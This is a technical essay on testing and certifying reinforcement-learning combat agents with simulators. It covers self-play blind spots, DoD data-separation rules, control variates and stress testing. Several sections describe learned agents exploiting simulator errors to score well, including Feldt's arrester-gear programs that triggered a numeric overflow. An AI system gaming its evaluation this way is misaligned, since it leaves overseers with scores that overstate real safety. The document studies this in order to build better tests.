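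Self-play replaces the scripted enemy with a second copy of the agent, and the two copies may discover tactics that no expert would have written down. But each copy practises only against tactics the other happens to try. A tactic that fails early in training, while both copies still fly badly, may disappear before either learns to use or counter it.

Suppose testers then fight the finished agent against its own earlier versions. Those versions attack from above in 60 per cent of fights, where the agent beats them nine times in ten, and from below in the other 40 per cent, where it wins eight times in ten. Its overall win rate is

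0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86%

The agent's earlier versions never tried splitting up a pair of aircraft to attack from both sides, so the figure of 86 per cent does not measure how well the agent handles that tactic. It might win only two fights in ten against it, and a human enemy needs to find only one such weakness.

Testers can search for tactics that beat the assistant before a real enemy finds them. They can freeze the assistant and train a new opponent solely to beat it, then repeat this from different starting points and report the assistant's worst result as well as its average. They can also have experienced pilots fly as the enemy after studying recordings of the assistant's earlier fights. DOT&E's guide recommends something similar for space systems, with an opposing commander who plans how to use the enemy's weapons together. Both methods test the assistant against an adaptive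 enemy better than a library of scripts does, but neither can reveal a tactic that depends on a missile or jamming mode missing from the simulator.

It is hard to tell from public information how often self-trained fighter agents fail against people who have studied them. The X-62A's dogfights with a crewed F-16 in 2023 might provide some evidence, but DARPA has not released the results.

### Live exercises use stand-ins too

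Defenders of synthetic threats reply that live exercises don't use real enemies either. A friendly pilot flies a friendly aircraft and imitates foreign tactics from a briefing. DOT&E says the Pentagon needs more aircraft that can imitate the most capable opponents, with modern electronically steered radars connected to digital jammers. It also lists a need for full-scale targets that represent foreign fighters.

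In many live trials, the weapons are simulated too. Range instruments track the real aircraft while a computer calculates whether each simulated missile would have hit. If the computer's missile model is wrong, a live trial will have the same error as one in a simulator. People can also play the enemy badly. In February and March 2019, the F-35 team flew a series of invalid trials against radar emulators, partly because the emulators' operators lacked training and practice. Live flying provides real air, sensors and crews on the friendly side, but it improves the enemy side much less unless testers have genuine foreign equipment.

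Simulation also has an advantage that live exercises can't match, which is that testers can repeat an engagement with many different enemies. An exercise usually has one stand-in, with one radar and one set of habits. A simulator can run the same shot against crews who react after 5 seconds, 10 seconds or 30, with and without jamming. (It can also put many of them in the air at once, as it did in the F-35's simulated trials.)

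This would make the adviser in the invented example considerably more useful. At 31 kilometres, the kill probability is at least 67 per cent under all three assumptions about the enemy. At 37 kilometres, it could be anything from zero to 67 per cent. An adviser that showed the lowest figure, or the whole range, would let the pilot see that the shot at 31 kilometres is fairly safe, while the one at 37 depends on the opponent being slow. An official could give credit for the recommendation at 31 kilometres without knowing which assumption is correct, provided that real crews behave somewhere within the range the three assumptions cover.

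No range of simulated enemies is certain to include the real one, and with a very wide range the lowest figure may be too low for the adviser ever to recommend firing. Intelligence analysts, not the developer, should decide which enemies are plausible enough to include, because a narrower range makes the developer's product look better.

### Claims that hold for a stated threat set

Simulated engagements can therefore support a claim about performance against a particular set of threats. For the launch adviser, the claim might read: "When the program shows 70 per cent or more, at least 60 per cent of shots succeed against the aircraft on this year's threat list, if their crews take at least 5 seconds to react, pull no more than 7 g and use only the listed jamming techniques." Analysts can check each condition against intelligence, and a pilot can learn the main ones. "The adviser is 94 per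 cent accurate" would be much easier to remember, but it omits any description of the enemy.

Such a claim holds only until the intelligence changes. The official can decide in advance which changes would end it, such as a new missile-warning sensor, a new jamming mode or a report that enemy crews now turn within 3 seconds. After such a change, developers could repeat the simulations fairly quickly, since forty computers like the one used for PoKER could run all its launches in about a day. Validating the new threat model is likely to take much longer. When GAO examined the system in 2019, Pentagon policy required intelligence organisations to update their standard threat assessments only every two years, and some said they lacked the staff to do it annually.

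Airworthiness claims are less fragile, because the jet's load limits stay the same when the enemy buys a new missile. Officials would still need to check that the earlier runs, or a runtime safeguard, cover any new manoeuvres the jet makes in response.

The intelligence behind claims about combat is most likely to change in the first few days of a war. If enemy crews turn sooner than the threat list allows, the adviser's percentages will no longer be supported, even though pilots are using them. The air force would need to decide beforehand whether the display should then go blank, switch to more cautious figures or keep showing the same figures with a warning.

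## Can one simulator both train and test the assistant?

The launch adviser in the invented example would pass any test its makers ran in their own simulator, because the targets in the test would react as slowly as the targets in training. When developers train and test an assistant in the same simulator, the simulator's errors affect both, and the test can't reveal them. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it keeps whatever behaviour scores best, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

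### How training favours a simulator's mistakes

The survival rate that a simulator reports for a tactic π has two parts:

S(π) = R(π) + e(π)

*R* is the real survival rate and *e* is the simulator's error for that tactic. Training searches for the highest *S* and can raise it by finding better tactics or tactics that the simulator overrates. The score doesn't show which has happened.

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 tactics, each with a true survival rate of 80 per cent. The simulator's errors in estimating these rates are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The tactic that scores best will typically have an error of about 3.2 standard deviations, or 16 points, so the simulator will put its survival rate at about 96 per cent. A tester who runs that tactic another million times in the same simulator will get about 96 per cent again.

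Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They show that errors which are neutral on average still produce an optimistic result once an optimiser has chosen among them:

E [ max over π of S(π) ] ≥ max over π of E [ S(π) ]

In the example, the left side is 96 and the right side is 80. Developers can shrink the bias by training on more randomly varied versions of the simulator, but this does not correct an error that every version contains.

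Errors that make the task harder are less dangerous. The mistake that van Hamersveld and colleagues found in their drone simulator hindered the aircraft in turns, so the network had little to exploit. The network's simulated performance dropped only slightly when they corrected the mistake.

### Software that learned the flaw

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how a researcher named Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm in 1997 to produce control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The algorithm, which repeatedly varies the programs that score best, almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs created a force so large that the simulator could not store its value. The value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on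 the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Running more landings in the same simulator would not have exposed the error, because the same commands would have caused the same overflow.

Evolutionary search, like reinforcement learning, rewards exploiting a simulator's errors. Feldt grew suspicious because the task should have been hard. An exploit that resembles good flying would be much harder to notice. For example, a simulated missile might correct its course 10 times a second while the real one does so 100 times. An agent could learn to turn hard just after a correction, and a pilot watching the replay would see a well-timed last-moment break.

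Fixing one flaw in a simulator does not show that no others remain. In another anecdote from the collection, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. They patched their model, but the search found a second way to violate the laws of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

A robotics study shows why a test in the training simulator can miss a failure. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, so that developers can train walking policies inside it. Singh trained policies in such simulators and then ran them in a conventional physics model. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still there. The recordings that the system's original developers released contain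 no falls, so a simulator trained only on them has no examples of falls. A test inside such a simulator registers a fall only if the network predicts one, so a policy could pass that test and still fall in the physics model. Singh built the physics model by hand and used no real robot, but the original developers' own policy walked well in it, which shows that walking in the model was possible.

### Rules for keeping data apart

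DoDM 5000.101, the DoD manual on AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024), sorts data into four sets. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, so the last column below shows only one way the rules might carry over to it.

| Set | Rule in the manual | Possible equivalent for an agent trained in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train on it; nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance | Every engagement the agent has fought while learning |
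| Validation | Comes from the same population as the training data; developers use it to adjust the learning process | New engagements for comparing agents and adjusting rewards |
| Test | May come from the same population; developers and testers share it | An agreed list of scenarios for the finished agent |
| Independent test | Shares no instance with the other sets; developers never see it; may be real, synthetic or both | Scenarios and opponents that only the testers hold, preferably in a different simulator |

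The ban on shared instances restricts testers much less when a simulator creates each engagement from random numbers than when they use a fixed collection of radar images. Testers could comply by changing the random seed, which could give them a million engagements new to the agent, but any error in the simulator's missile model would recur in all of them. Since the independent set may be entirely synthetic, the wording doesn't clearly stop testers from generating it in the training simulator. The manual does require the set to be operationally representative, but showing that it is would still take evidence from outside the simulator.

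Keeping the test scenarios secret also becomes less effective as they are reused. If developers submit 20 versions of an agent, receive a score for each and keep the best, they have used the secret scenarios to choose it. Its score will be somewhat inflated, like that of the best-looking tactic among the thousand. The manual suggests that the independent set could grow over time, which would help if testers added scenarios quickly enough.

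DoDM 5000.102, the companion manual on simulation (DoD, 2024), forbids teams to validate a simulation with data they used to create, fit or train it. For conventional software, this rule mainly keeps the simulator's validation independent. But an agent trained in the simulator also learns indirectly from those data. If engineers use data from a flight to correct the simulated drag and then retrain the agent, that flight is no longer independent evidence about the simulator or the agent.

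Holding back some recordings for testing is not enough if they all show the same kind of motion. Singh made 18 copies of a published simulator of a walking robot and trained them further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. A recording covers the situations that some earlier controller got into, and a new agent may get into others. The held-back recordings therefore need to include some flights by the agent itself. Singh also had some success checking each simulator by running a policy in it that was already known to walk well. An air force could similarly check whether its simulator reproduces the engagements of an agent that already has a flight record.

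### When a flight stops being independent

Suppose a simulator predicts that a jet will come out of a hard turn at 380 knots, but in flight it comes out at 350. Engineers increase the simulated drag until the simulator also gives 350, then retrain the agent. The flight is good evidence that the old version of the simulator was wrong, but almost no evidence that the new one is right, because the engineers adjusted it to match. The original drag may have been correct and the engine model wrong, which only another flight under different conditions could show.

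DoD wants teams to repeat this cycle of prediction, live test and correction throughout development, so following its advice uses up the data that its validation rule requires. A team can, to some extent, use each flight for both validation and tuning if it records its prediction before take-off and compares it with the result before tuning. If the prediction errors over four rounds are 30, 18, 11 and 9 knots, the team's method is probably working, but the version produced by the fourth round has not itself been tested. In a programme that changes its software as often as Air Combat Evolution did, few flights would test the version that enters service.

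Some data remain useful after the agent changes. For example, testers can still check a flight model against a recording of how the jet responds to the stick, as long as nobody has tuned the model to that recording. The old agent's win rate is much weaker evidence about the new agent.

### Dividing 100 flights

An air force with an invented budget of 100 flights might divide them like this:

| Purpose | Flights | Who holds the data | When the data stop being independent |
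|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the simulator, in four rounds of ten | 40 | Developer | When engineers first tune to them |
| Final check of the simulator | 20 | Test agency | When engineers see the results and change the simulator |
| Final test of the finished agent | 30 | Test agency | When developers retrain the agent in response |
| Repeats after a failure | 10 | Test agency | As for the check they repeat |

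Pilots and early agents would fly the 20 flights for the simulator check at intervals during the project, and the agency would withhold the recordings from the simulator's engineers. If the simulator then failed, the engineers would want to see why, but showing them all 20 recordings would leave no unseen ones for the next attempt. The agency could instead release ten and keep ten.

The 30 final flights, with one fight in each, are enough to expose a large error. Suppose the simulator predicts that the agent will win 90 per cent of its fights, but the true figure is 70 per cent. If the agency rejects the prediction after seven or more losses, it will catch the error about 84 per cent of the time and wrongly reject a correct prediction less than 3 per cent of the time. DoD expects teams to do this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before they collect the data.

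If the developer releases three updates and the agency spends ten flights on each, the agency could reject an update only after four losses in ten if it wants to keep wrongful rejections equally rare. It would then catch the same error only about 35 per cent of the time. An air force that wants frequent updates must therefore buy more flights, accept weaker checks, or limit what an update may change.

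Developers could fairly complain that this budget leaves them unable to use 60 flights that could have made the simulator more accurate, and that some of the agent's faults may come from errors those flights would have exposed. Giving them all 100 flights would probably produce a better simulator, but the air force would have no independent way to check its accuracy.

### Other ways to separate training from testing

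The easiest precaution is to test the simulator before training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends running simple scripted policies in it, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad. If a jet that never turns keeps escaping missiles that should hit it, the simulator is wrong. This test would catch obvious faults, but it might have missed Feldt's, which appeared only at forces that few people would think to script.

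A second simulator, built by another team, can expose errors in the first. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. *Crazyflow* (2026) presents a drone simulator whose position errors, measured against real flights, were at least 46 per cent smaller than those of widely used simulators of the same small drone. If simulators of such a simple aircraft differ that much, simulators of a fighter probably also differ enough to reveal errors.

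Using separate simulators for training and testing can be expensive. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, warns that measurements fitted to one simulator may not carry over to another, leaving teams locked into the one they have. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Air Combat Evolution took tens of millions of dollars and the work of hundreds of specialists, though that investment covered much more than simulators. The paper also argues that researchers need both easily adjusted training environments and conventional simulations. An air force could use both by letting the company train its agent in a fast environment and then testing the agent in a detailed government simulator. The company would have to stay out of the government's simulator, or its agent could learn that simulator's flaws too.

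Government-held scenarios cost less. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate team write a verification plan that the developers cannot see. In its example, a simulated wheeled vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of runs and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The vehicle met both requirements in the developers' 1,000 random trials. The verification team then started 250 runs close to an obstacle. The vehicle reached its goal in only 57.6 per cent of them and spent an average of more than 23 steps in unsafe zones.

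The hidden scenarios revealed a weakness in the agent but could not have revealed a flaw in the simulator, because every trial took place in that same simulator. Imrie and colleagues assume that it captures the vehicle perfectly. If the simulated wheels had gripped the floor better than real ones, both teams would have got the same wrong answer. The researchers plan to extend the work to a physical robot.

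### Qualifying the simulator as a tool

Developers could also treat the training simulator as a tool that needs qualification under DO-330. TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* explains that tool qualification is meant to keep the risk from a tool's errors acceptably low. One way to do this is to show that a later stage of development would detect the errors.

When one simulator both trains and tests the agent, the same simulator error can cause a fault in the agent and then hide it during testing, so that only the flight tests can find it. A separate test simulator may catch faults that the training simulator introduced, so the training simulator can arguably be held to a lower standard. A developer who saves money by using a single simulator should therefore expect to spend more on qualifying it.

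Current tool qualification criteria do not fit machine learning very well. Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, propose extending them to the tools that manage training data and train the models. Even with better criteria, qualification would mainly show that a simulator does what its specification requires. It could catch a numeric overflow, but if the specification underestimates how hard the enemy's missile can turn, a qualified simulator will reproduce that mistake.

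### What proposals ask of the training environment

Several detailed proposals for certifying machine learning leave out reinforcement learning. NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) covers only supervised learning. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue that existing standards can already cover some systems whose failure would have only minor effects, but they limit this argument to supervised learning that stops before the software enters service.

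Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) take on reinforcement learning directly in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*. They sort applications into four levels by how much harm they could do and how much authority they have:

| Level | Training environment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| D (lowest) | The developer declares that it fairly represents real operations | The developer declares that nothing has got worse |
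| C | The developer proves a good degree of similarity | Extensive robustness tests |
| B | The developer proves similarity, and identifies and validates the main uncertainties | A new certification |
| A (highest) | Real but safe operations, or a high-fidelity simulator covering all possible ranges of uncertainty | A new certification after any change at all |

An agent that flies a crewed jet through evasive manoeuvres would probably belong at Level A, and it's hard to see how it could qualify. Its developer might cover all the plausible winds and aircraft weights, but nobody can list every tactic an enemy might use. Under the rule on retraining, developers also could no longer change an agent and fly it again within hours, except in experiments.

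Imrie and colleagues ask for four properties instead of fixed levels. The simulator should reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the conditions in which the system will operate (completeness) and give the agent the kinds of input it will receive in service (relevance). The training plan should make the agent explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice (balance). These requirements are sensible, and a missile-evasion simulator could meet them more easily for the jet than for the missile.

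Both proposals focus on how closely the training environment resembles the real one. Neither requires testing in a different simulator, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave guidance on building simulators for testing to later work. An agent could therefore satisfy much of either proposal while being trained and tested in the same simulator, where any remaining errors would affect both.

### Two simulators with the same source

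Requiring a second simulator would close that gap only if it had different errors, and simulators often share components. Sun and Tan built BVR Sim on JSBSim, an open-source library of flight models, and they list two other air-combat simulators that use it, BVR Gym and LAG. According to *BVR Gym* (2024), the simulator for the AlphaDogfight Trials also used JSBSim. Pope and colleagues describe JSBSim as generally considered very accurate, but an agent that trained in one of these simulators and passed its tests in another might still have met the same aerodynamic errors in both.

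How much this matters depends on the correlation, ρ, between the two simulators' errors. If the errors are equally large on average and follow bell curves, then

expected overestimate in the second simulator = ρ × overestimate in the first

The best-looking of the 1,000 tactics scored 96 per cent in the first simulator, but its true figure was 80. In a second simulator with unrelated errors, it would score about 80. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would score 88, which would alert the testers to a problem but still be 8 points too high. With a correlation of 1, it would score 96 again, which would appear to confirm the first result.

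For combat, the most important shared source is intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on American threat models, so two teams that follow the rules may well start from the same assessment of an enemy missile. This keeps their results comparable, but it also makes their errors more correlated where the uncertainty is greatest. Two separately written programs could easily share a wrong estimate of how hard the missile turns, though they would be unlikely to share an arithmetic overflow or a steering update that is too slow.

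An official should therefore ask where each part of the second simulator came from, including the flight model, the missile's software, the threat data and the opponents' tactics. Reserved flights can check the flight model even if both teams took it from the same library, but flights against a simulated missile cannot check the threat data. The second team would add more by testing the agent across the whole range of values that analysts consider plausible for the missile's turning ability than by writing new code that uses the same best guess.

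## How many live tests can simulated runs replace?

In the hypothetical budget of 100 flights, the test agency kept 30 for the finished agent. If the agent survives 80 per cent of them, the agency can estimate its true survival rate only to within about 14 percentage points either way. Testers can reduce this margin of error without flying more by repeating each flight in the simulator and adding many more simulated runs. The margin shrinks more the more closely the simulated results track the live ones, engagement by engagement.

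### Pairing flights with simulated runs

Suppose testers fly *n* engagements and record a result, *F*, for each, such as the distance by which the missile missed. They then start the simulator from the same height, speed, wind and geometry as each flight, and record the simulated result, *G*. Finally they run *N* further engagements in the simulator alone, with results *G′*. Their estimate of the average live result is

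estimate = mean of F + β × (mean of G′ − mean of G)

The bracket corrects for luck in the choice of flights. Say the missile missed by 80 metres on average in 100 flights, by 106 metres in the matched simulated runs, and by 100 metres in 10,000 further runs. The flights evidently began from slightly easy positions, so the testers lower the live figure. With β at 0.9, they arrive at about 75 metres. The simulator may be far too generous throughout, but that error is in both simulated averages and cancels out. (It cancels only if the testers draw the flights and the extra runs at random from the same range of engagements.)

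Statisticians call this method control variates. To find the best β, let σ² be the variance of a single result, equal in flight and simulation, and let *r* be the correlation between *F* and *G*. For independent runs, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n)(1 − 2βr + β²) + β²σ²/N

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = rN/(n + N), and substituting that value leaves

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − r²N/(n + N)]

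With live runs alone, the variance would be σ²/*n*, so adding the simulated runs multiplies it by the term in square brackets. Dividing *n* by that term gives the number of live runs that would be equally precise without a simulator. For 100 flights, 10,000 further simulated runs and a correlation of 0.9, the term is 1 − 0.81 × 0.99, or about 0.198, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 505 flights alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent is about 133 flights.

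| Correlation | 1,000 further runs | 10,000 further runs | Unlimited further runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 194 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 379 | 505 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 3,378 | 5,025 |

Beyond the first thousand or so, extra runs add little unless the correlation is very high. A high correlation is harder to reach than it sounds. If the agent survives 80 per cent of engagements in both settings, a correlation of 0.5 means that the simulator and the flight give the same outcome in 84 engagements out of 100, yet 10,000 runs of such a simulator add only as much information as 33 extra flights. A correlation of 0.9 requires the same outcome in about 97 engagements out of 100.

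The testers also have to estimate the correlation from the same few flights. With 100 pairs and results that follow a bell curve, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.85 to 0.93, so the 505 flights' worth of evidence could be as little as 360 or as much as 710. The flights must also be reserved live data. If engineers had tuned the simulator to them, the measured correlation might be 0.95 when the correlation on new flights was 0.5, and the developer would claim about 940 flights' worth of evidence instead of 133.

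Nor can pairing correct an error that the flights share with the simulator, such as a flaw in the simulated missiles of *Have Remy*.

### Simulated runs on their own

Without the matched flights, nothing cancels the simulator's bias, and more simulated runs do not reduce it. Suppose an agent crashes only under one combination of events, which occurs once in 10,000 real engagements, and the simulator leaves that combination out. The agent could pass ten million simulated runs without a crash. Testers using the zero-failure rule would then claim a crash rate below three in ten million, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. A hundred live flights would probably not expose the mistake, because there is a 99% chance that none of them would end in a crash either.

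Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish such false confidence from false alarms, which are simulated failures that never happen in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can lead to an unsafe system being put into service. Most of the 235 studies they review try to narrow the gap between simulated and real driving tests, chiefly by making scenes, traffic and sensor images more realistic. They point out that a more realistic picture does not by itself show that the vehicle will behave the same way or that a simulated test will give the same pass or fail result as a physical one.

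### Savings in tests of cars and robots

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to tests of a self-driving car. They rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and ran the same driving software there. At road junctions, they measured how close the car came to the nearest vehicle, using 138 matched pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulated runs. The resulting average was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. Even a perfect simulator could not have raised that figure above 919, the number of pairs and further runs combined.

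The correlation in that test was 0.995, which would be hard to match in a combat simulator. The car's simulator worked from sensor recordings of the scene it was reproducing. A dogfight also has a human opponent, who will respond differently to a slightly different move. If engineers replay the opponent's recorded path instead, the opponent no longer reacts to the agent.

Results for robots have been weaker. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested two programs that pick up objects with a robot arm. They used prediction-powered inference, which is closely related to control variates but in its basic form fixes β at 1. If *F* and *G* have equal variance σ², each difference *F* − *G* then has a variance of 2(1 − *r*)σ², so the simulator helps only if the correlation *r* is above 0.5. The table also includes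 Luo and colleagues' test of how accurately a four-legged robot held a commanded speed.

| Test | Matched pairs | Correlation | Saving in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Robot arm, program trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, general-purpose program | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Same program, easier starting positions only | 60 | −0.05 | None |
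| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | None |

The saving can be fragile, as the results for the general-purpose program show. Badithela and colleagues placed the objects in four starting positions, one of which was hard both in reality and in simulation. When they excluded that position, the correlation vanished. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail. An air force could have the same problem if its simulator correctly rated head-on attacks as more dangerous than attacks from behind but could not predict which head-on attacks the agent would lose.

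The savings with the arm were also smaller than the variance formula suggests. At a correlation of 0.72, with 700 further runs, 60 pairs should be worth about 115 live tests under the formula, a saving of nearly half. Part of the shortfall comes from fixing β at 1, and part from Badithela and colleagues' use of wider error margins that hold for small samples. They criticise the margins in *Sim2Val* for relying on a variance estimated from the same few pairs. In their own trial, where they knew the right answer, margins of that kind contained it less often as they added simulated runs. The wider margins are better for certification because an official can't tell afterwards that a margin was too narrow.

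Adding simulated runs could not fix the poor results in the arm tests either. Badithela and colleagues used up to 50,000 runs, reusing objects to reach that number, but their main method stopped improving within the first 5,000.

Luo and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.07 to about 0.6 by training a small network to predict the four-legged robot's real error from its simulated error and the commanded speed. But the training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6 per cent.

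Many claims about simulators use a different kind of correlation, which is easy to confuse with this one. *DreamTrue* (2026) presents a learned video simulator for two-armed robots and reports a rank correlation of 0.94 across 24 combinations of task, program and difficulty. The simulator therefore puts the combinations in nearly the right order, which is useful to a developer choosing between agents. But the variance formula needs the correlation between single runs of one agent, which can be much lower. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for validating such simulators against paired real outcomes, with a clear definition of what counts as one test. One study it cites used more than 1,600 real trials to check a video simulator's rankings of eight versions of a program.

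### Evidence from older versions

Combat agents change often, and each retrained version has few flights of its own. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, found a way for older versions to help. They trained a network on 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of a driving program, so that it learned which situations tend to go badly. They then used its predictions in place of matched simulated runs for the sixth version, which had 200 results. The variance fell by 38 per cent, which makes the 200 results worth about 325. (In this experiment a detailed simulation stood in for real driving.)

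The estimate stays unbiased even if the old versions behaved differently, because the new version's own results correct the network's errors. An official could therefore use the old versions' flights to make the estimate for the new version more precise, without assuming that the versions behave alike. But the new version must still fly in a fair sample of the conditions that the claim covers.

### Betting on the next flight

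Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, do without matched pairs. Their method tests every possible value of the success rate by betting against it. Take the claim that an agent wins half its fights. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money, places a bet before each flight, and multiplies the money by

1 + λ(y − 0.5)

where *y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and λ is the size of the bet, between −2 and 2. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. If it does reach 20, the tester rejects the claim. The values that survive form the error margin.

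The tester uses simulator results to choose λ. A cautious tester might set it at 1, so that each win multiplies the money by 1.5 and rejection takes eight straight wins. A tester whose simulators predict an excellent agent might set it at 1.8, so that five straight wins are enough. If the simulators are wrong, rejection takes longer, because a single loss at 1.8 removes nine-tenths of the money. The margin is still valid, because only live results change the money. Testers may also check the results after every flight and stop when they like, which would invalidate many ordinary tests.

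Chen and Weng report margins about 52 per cent narrower than those of rival methods on average, and about 32 per cent narrower with 30 or fewer live trials. Part of that gain must come from the betting itself, because in two of their robot tests the "simulators" were general-purpose probability distributions not fitted to the robot. The attraction for an official is that a developer gains nothing from a simulator that overstates its system's performance.

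### Searching for rare failures

All these methods estimate averages. For rare failures, engineers use simulation differently and make the dangerous cases common on purpose.

Importance sampling does this while keeping track of the true odds. Engineers first write down *p*(*x*), the probability of each set of conditions *x* in service. They choose a second distribution, *q*(*x*), in which dangerous conditions are more frequent, and draw the simulated runs from that. Each failure then counts not as 1 but as its weight, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so the estimated failure rate is

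(1/N) × sum over the failed runs of p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a dangerous geometry arises in one engagement in 10,000 and the agent crashes in a tenth of those, for an overall crash rate of one in 100,000. If engineers simulate that geometry in half of their runs, they weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 runs they should see about 500 crashes, and 500 × 0.0002/10,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs for the same precision.

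*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the method requires *q* to give some probability to every set of conditions in which the system fails. If engineers never draw a second dangerous geometry, the total omits its crashes. If they draw it too rarely, a single crash can make the estimate jump. In the example, one crash in an ordinary engagement would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate roughly twentyfold.

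Long engagements make the weights unstable. Suppose an engagement contains 50 random events, such as gusts and sensor errors, and engineers shift the odds of each by up to a quarter. The events' weights multiply, so the weight for the whole engagement can reach 1.25 to the power of 50, or about 70,000. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of automated-driving tests in industry, reports that practitioners considered the number of variables a key limitation.

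Subset simulation estimates the rate of a rare failure by approaching it in stages. For a diving jet, engineers might find the tenth of runs that come closest to the ground, start new runs from variations of those, and repeat. If the runs kept at the sixth stage are all crashes, the estimated crash rate is one in a million, and a few thousand runs might be enough to find it.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) sets out the estimator with the real world as *p* and the simulator as *q*, so that the weights would correct the simulator itself. To calculate those weights, engineers would have to know how often each situation occurs in real combat. Weighting also can't account for situations that occur in combat but never in the simulator.

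Adaptive stress testing drops the failure rate and looks for the likeliest way to fail. A second program controls everything random in the simulator and learns, by reinforcement learning, to make the system under test fail. Its score is

sum over the steps of log P(disturbance at that step)

with a heavy penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the highest score belongs to the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. A crash that needs three one-in-ten gusts beats one that needs a single one-in-10,000 gust. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search for near-collisions between airliners controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators, so it works on a simulator whose insides are too complicated to steer directly.

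*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how a validation team used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in encounters involving two or three aircraft, and reported its findings to the developers. The team also ran the search against ACAS X and its predecessor together to compare them. An air force could run the same comparison after each update to a combat agent, to look for engagements that the old version survives and the new one does not.

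By 2023, road-vehicle engineers had combined these ideas with a real car. They trained simulated traffic only on the dangerous moments, put it around the car on a test track, and reported that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a related method found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation had found none.

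All of these speed-ups reduce the number of runs needed to learn what happens in the test environment, but not the number of flights needed to show that the environment is accurate. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that simulated failures often do not occur on the real system, and that situations that look safe in simulation can still cause severe failures. Their method uses a limited number of real-system tests where a simulator, corrected by the results so far, predicts failures. It found up to twice as many failures as random choice or other search methods, in tasks that included a real four-legged robot.

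This is probably the best use of simulation for finding live failures. But flights that testers choose because they look dangerous are not a fair sample, so testers can't use them directly in a paired estimate of the average. They would have to record how likely they were to choose each flight and weight the results accordingly.

### Failures that no flight has shown

The paired estimator is weakest for the failures that matter most to an airworthiness official, such as rare crashes. If an agent crashes once in 1,000 engagements, a set of 100 live flights will contain no crash about nine times in ten. The live results are then all identical, so their correlation with the simulated results is undefined.

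One live crash is too few to measure the correlation between simulated and live results reliably. If the matched simulated run also crashed, and no other simulated run did, the measured correlation is 1, and 10,000 further simulated runs appear to replace 10,000 live flights. If the simulated jet survived that run and crashed in a different one, the correlation is about −0.01, and the further runs replace none. Testers would want at least ten live crashes before trusting the figure, but that would take about 10,000 flights, after which they would have little need for the simulator.

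A correlation measured on ordinary results is a poor substitute for one measured on failures or near-failures. In *Sim2Val*, one experiment compared a simple driving simulation, in which other road users ignore the car, with a more complex one in which they react. The correlation was 0.79 for the car's average deviation from its intended path near long vehicles, but about 0.43 for how often it came within a second of a collision at junctions. The scenes differed as well as the measures, so this comparison is only suggestive. Similarly, the simulators that *DreamTrue* set out to improve were least accurate where the robot usually failed, because they showed it completing grasps that it had missed.

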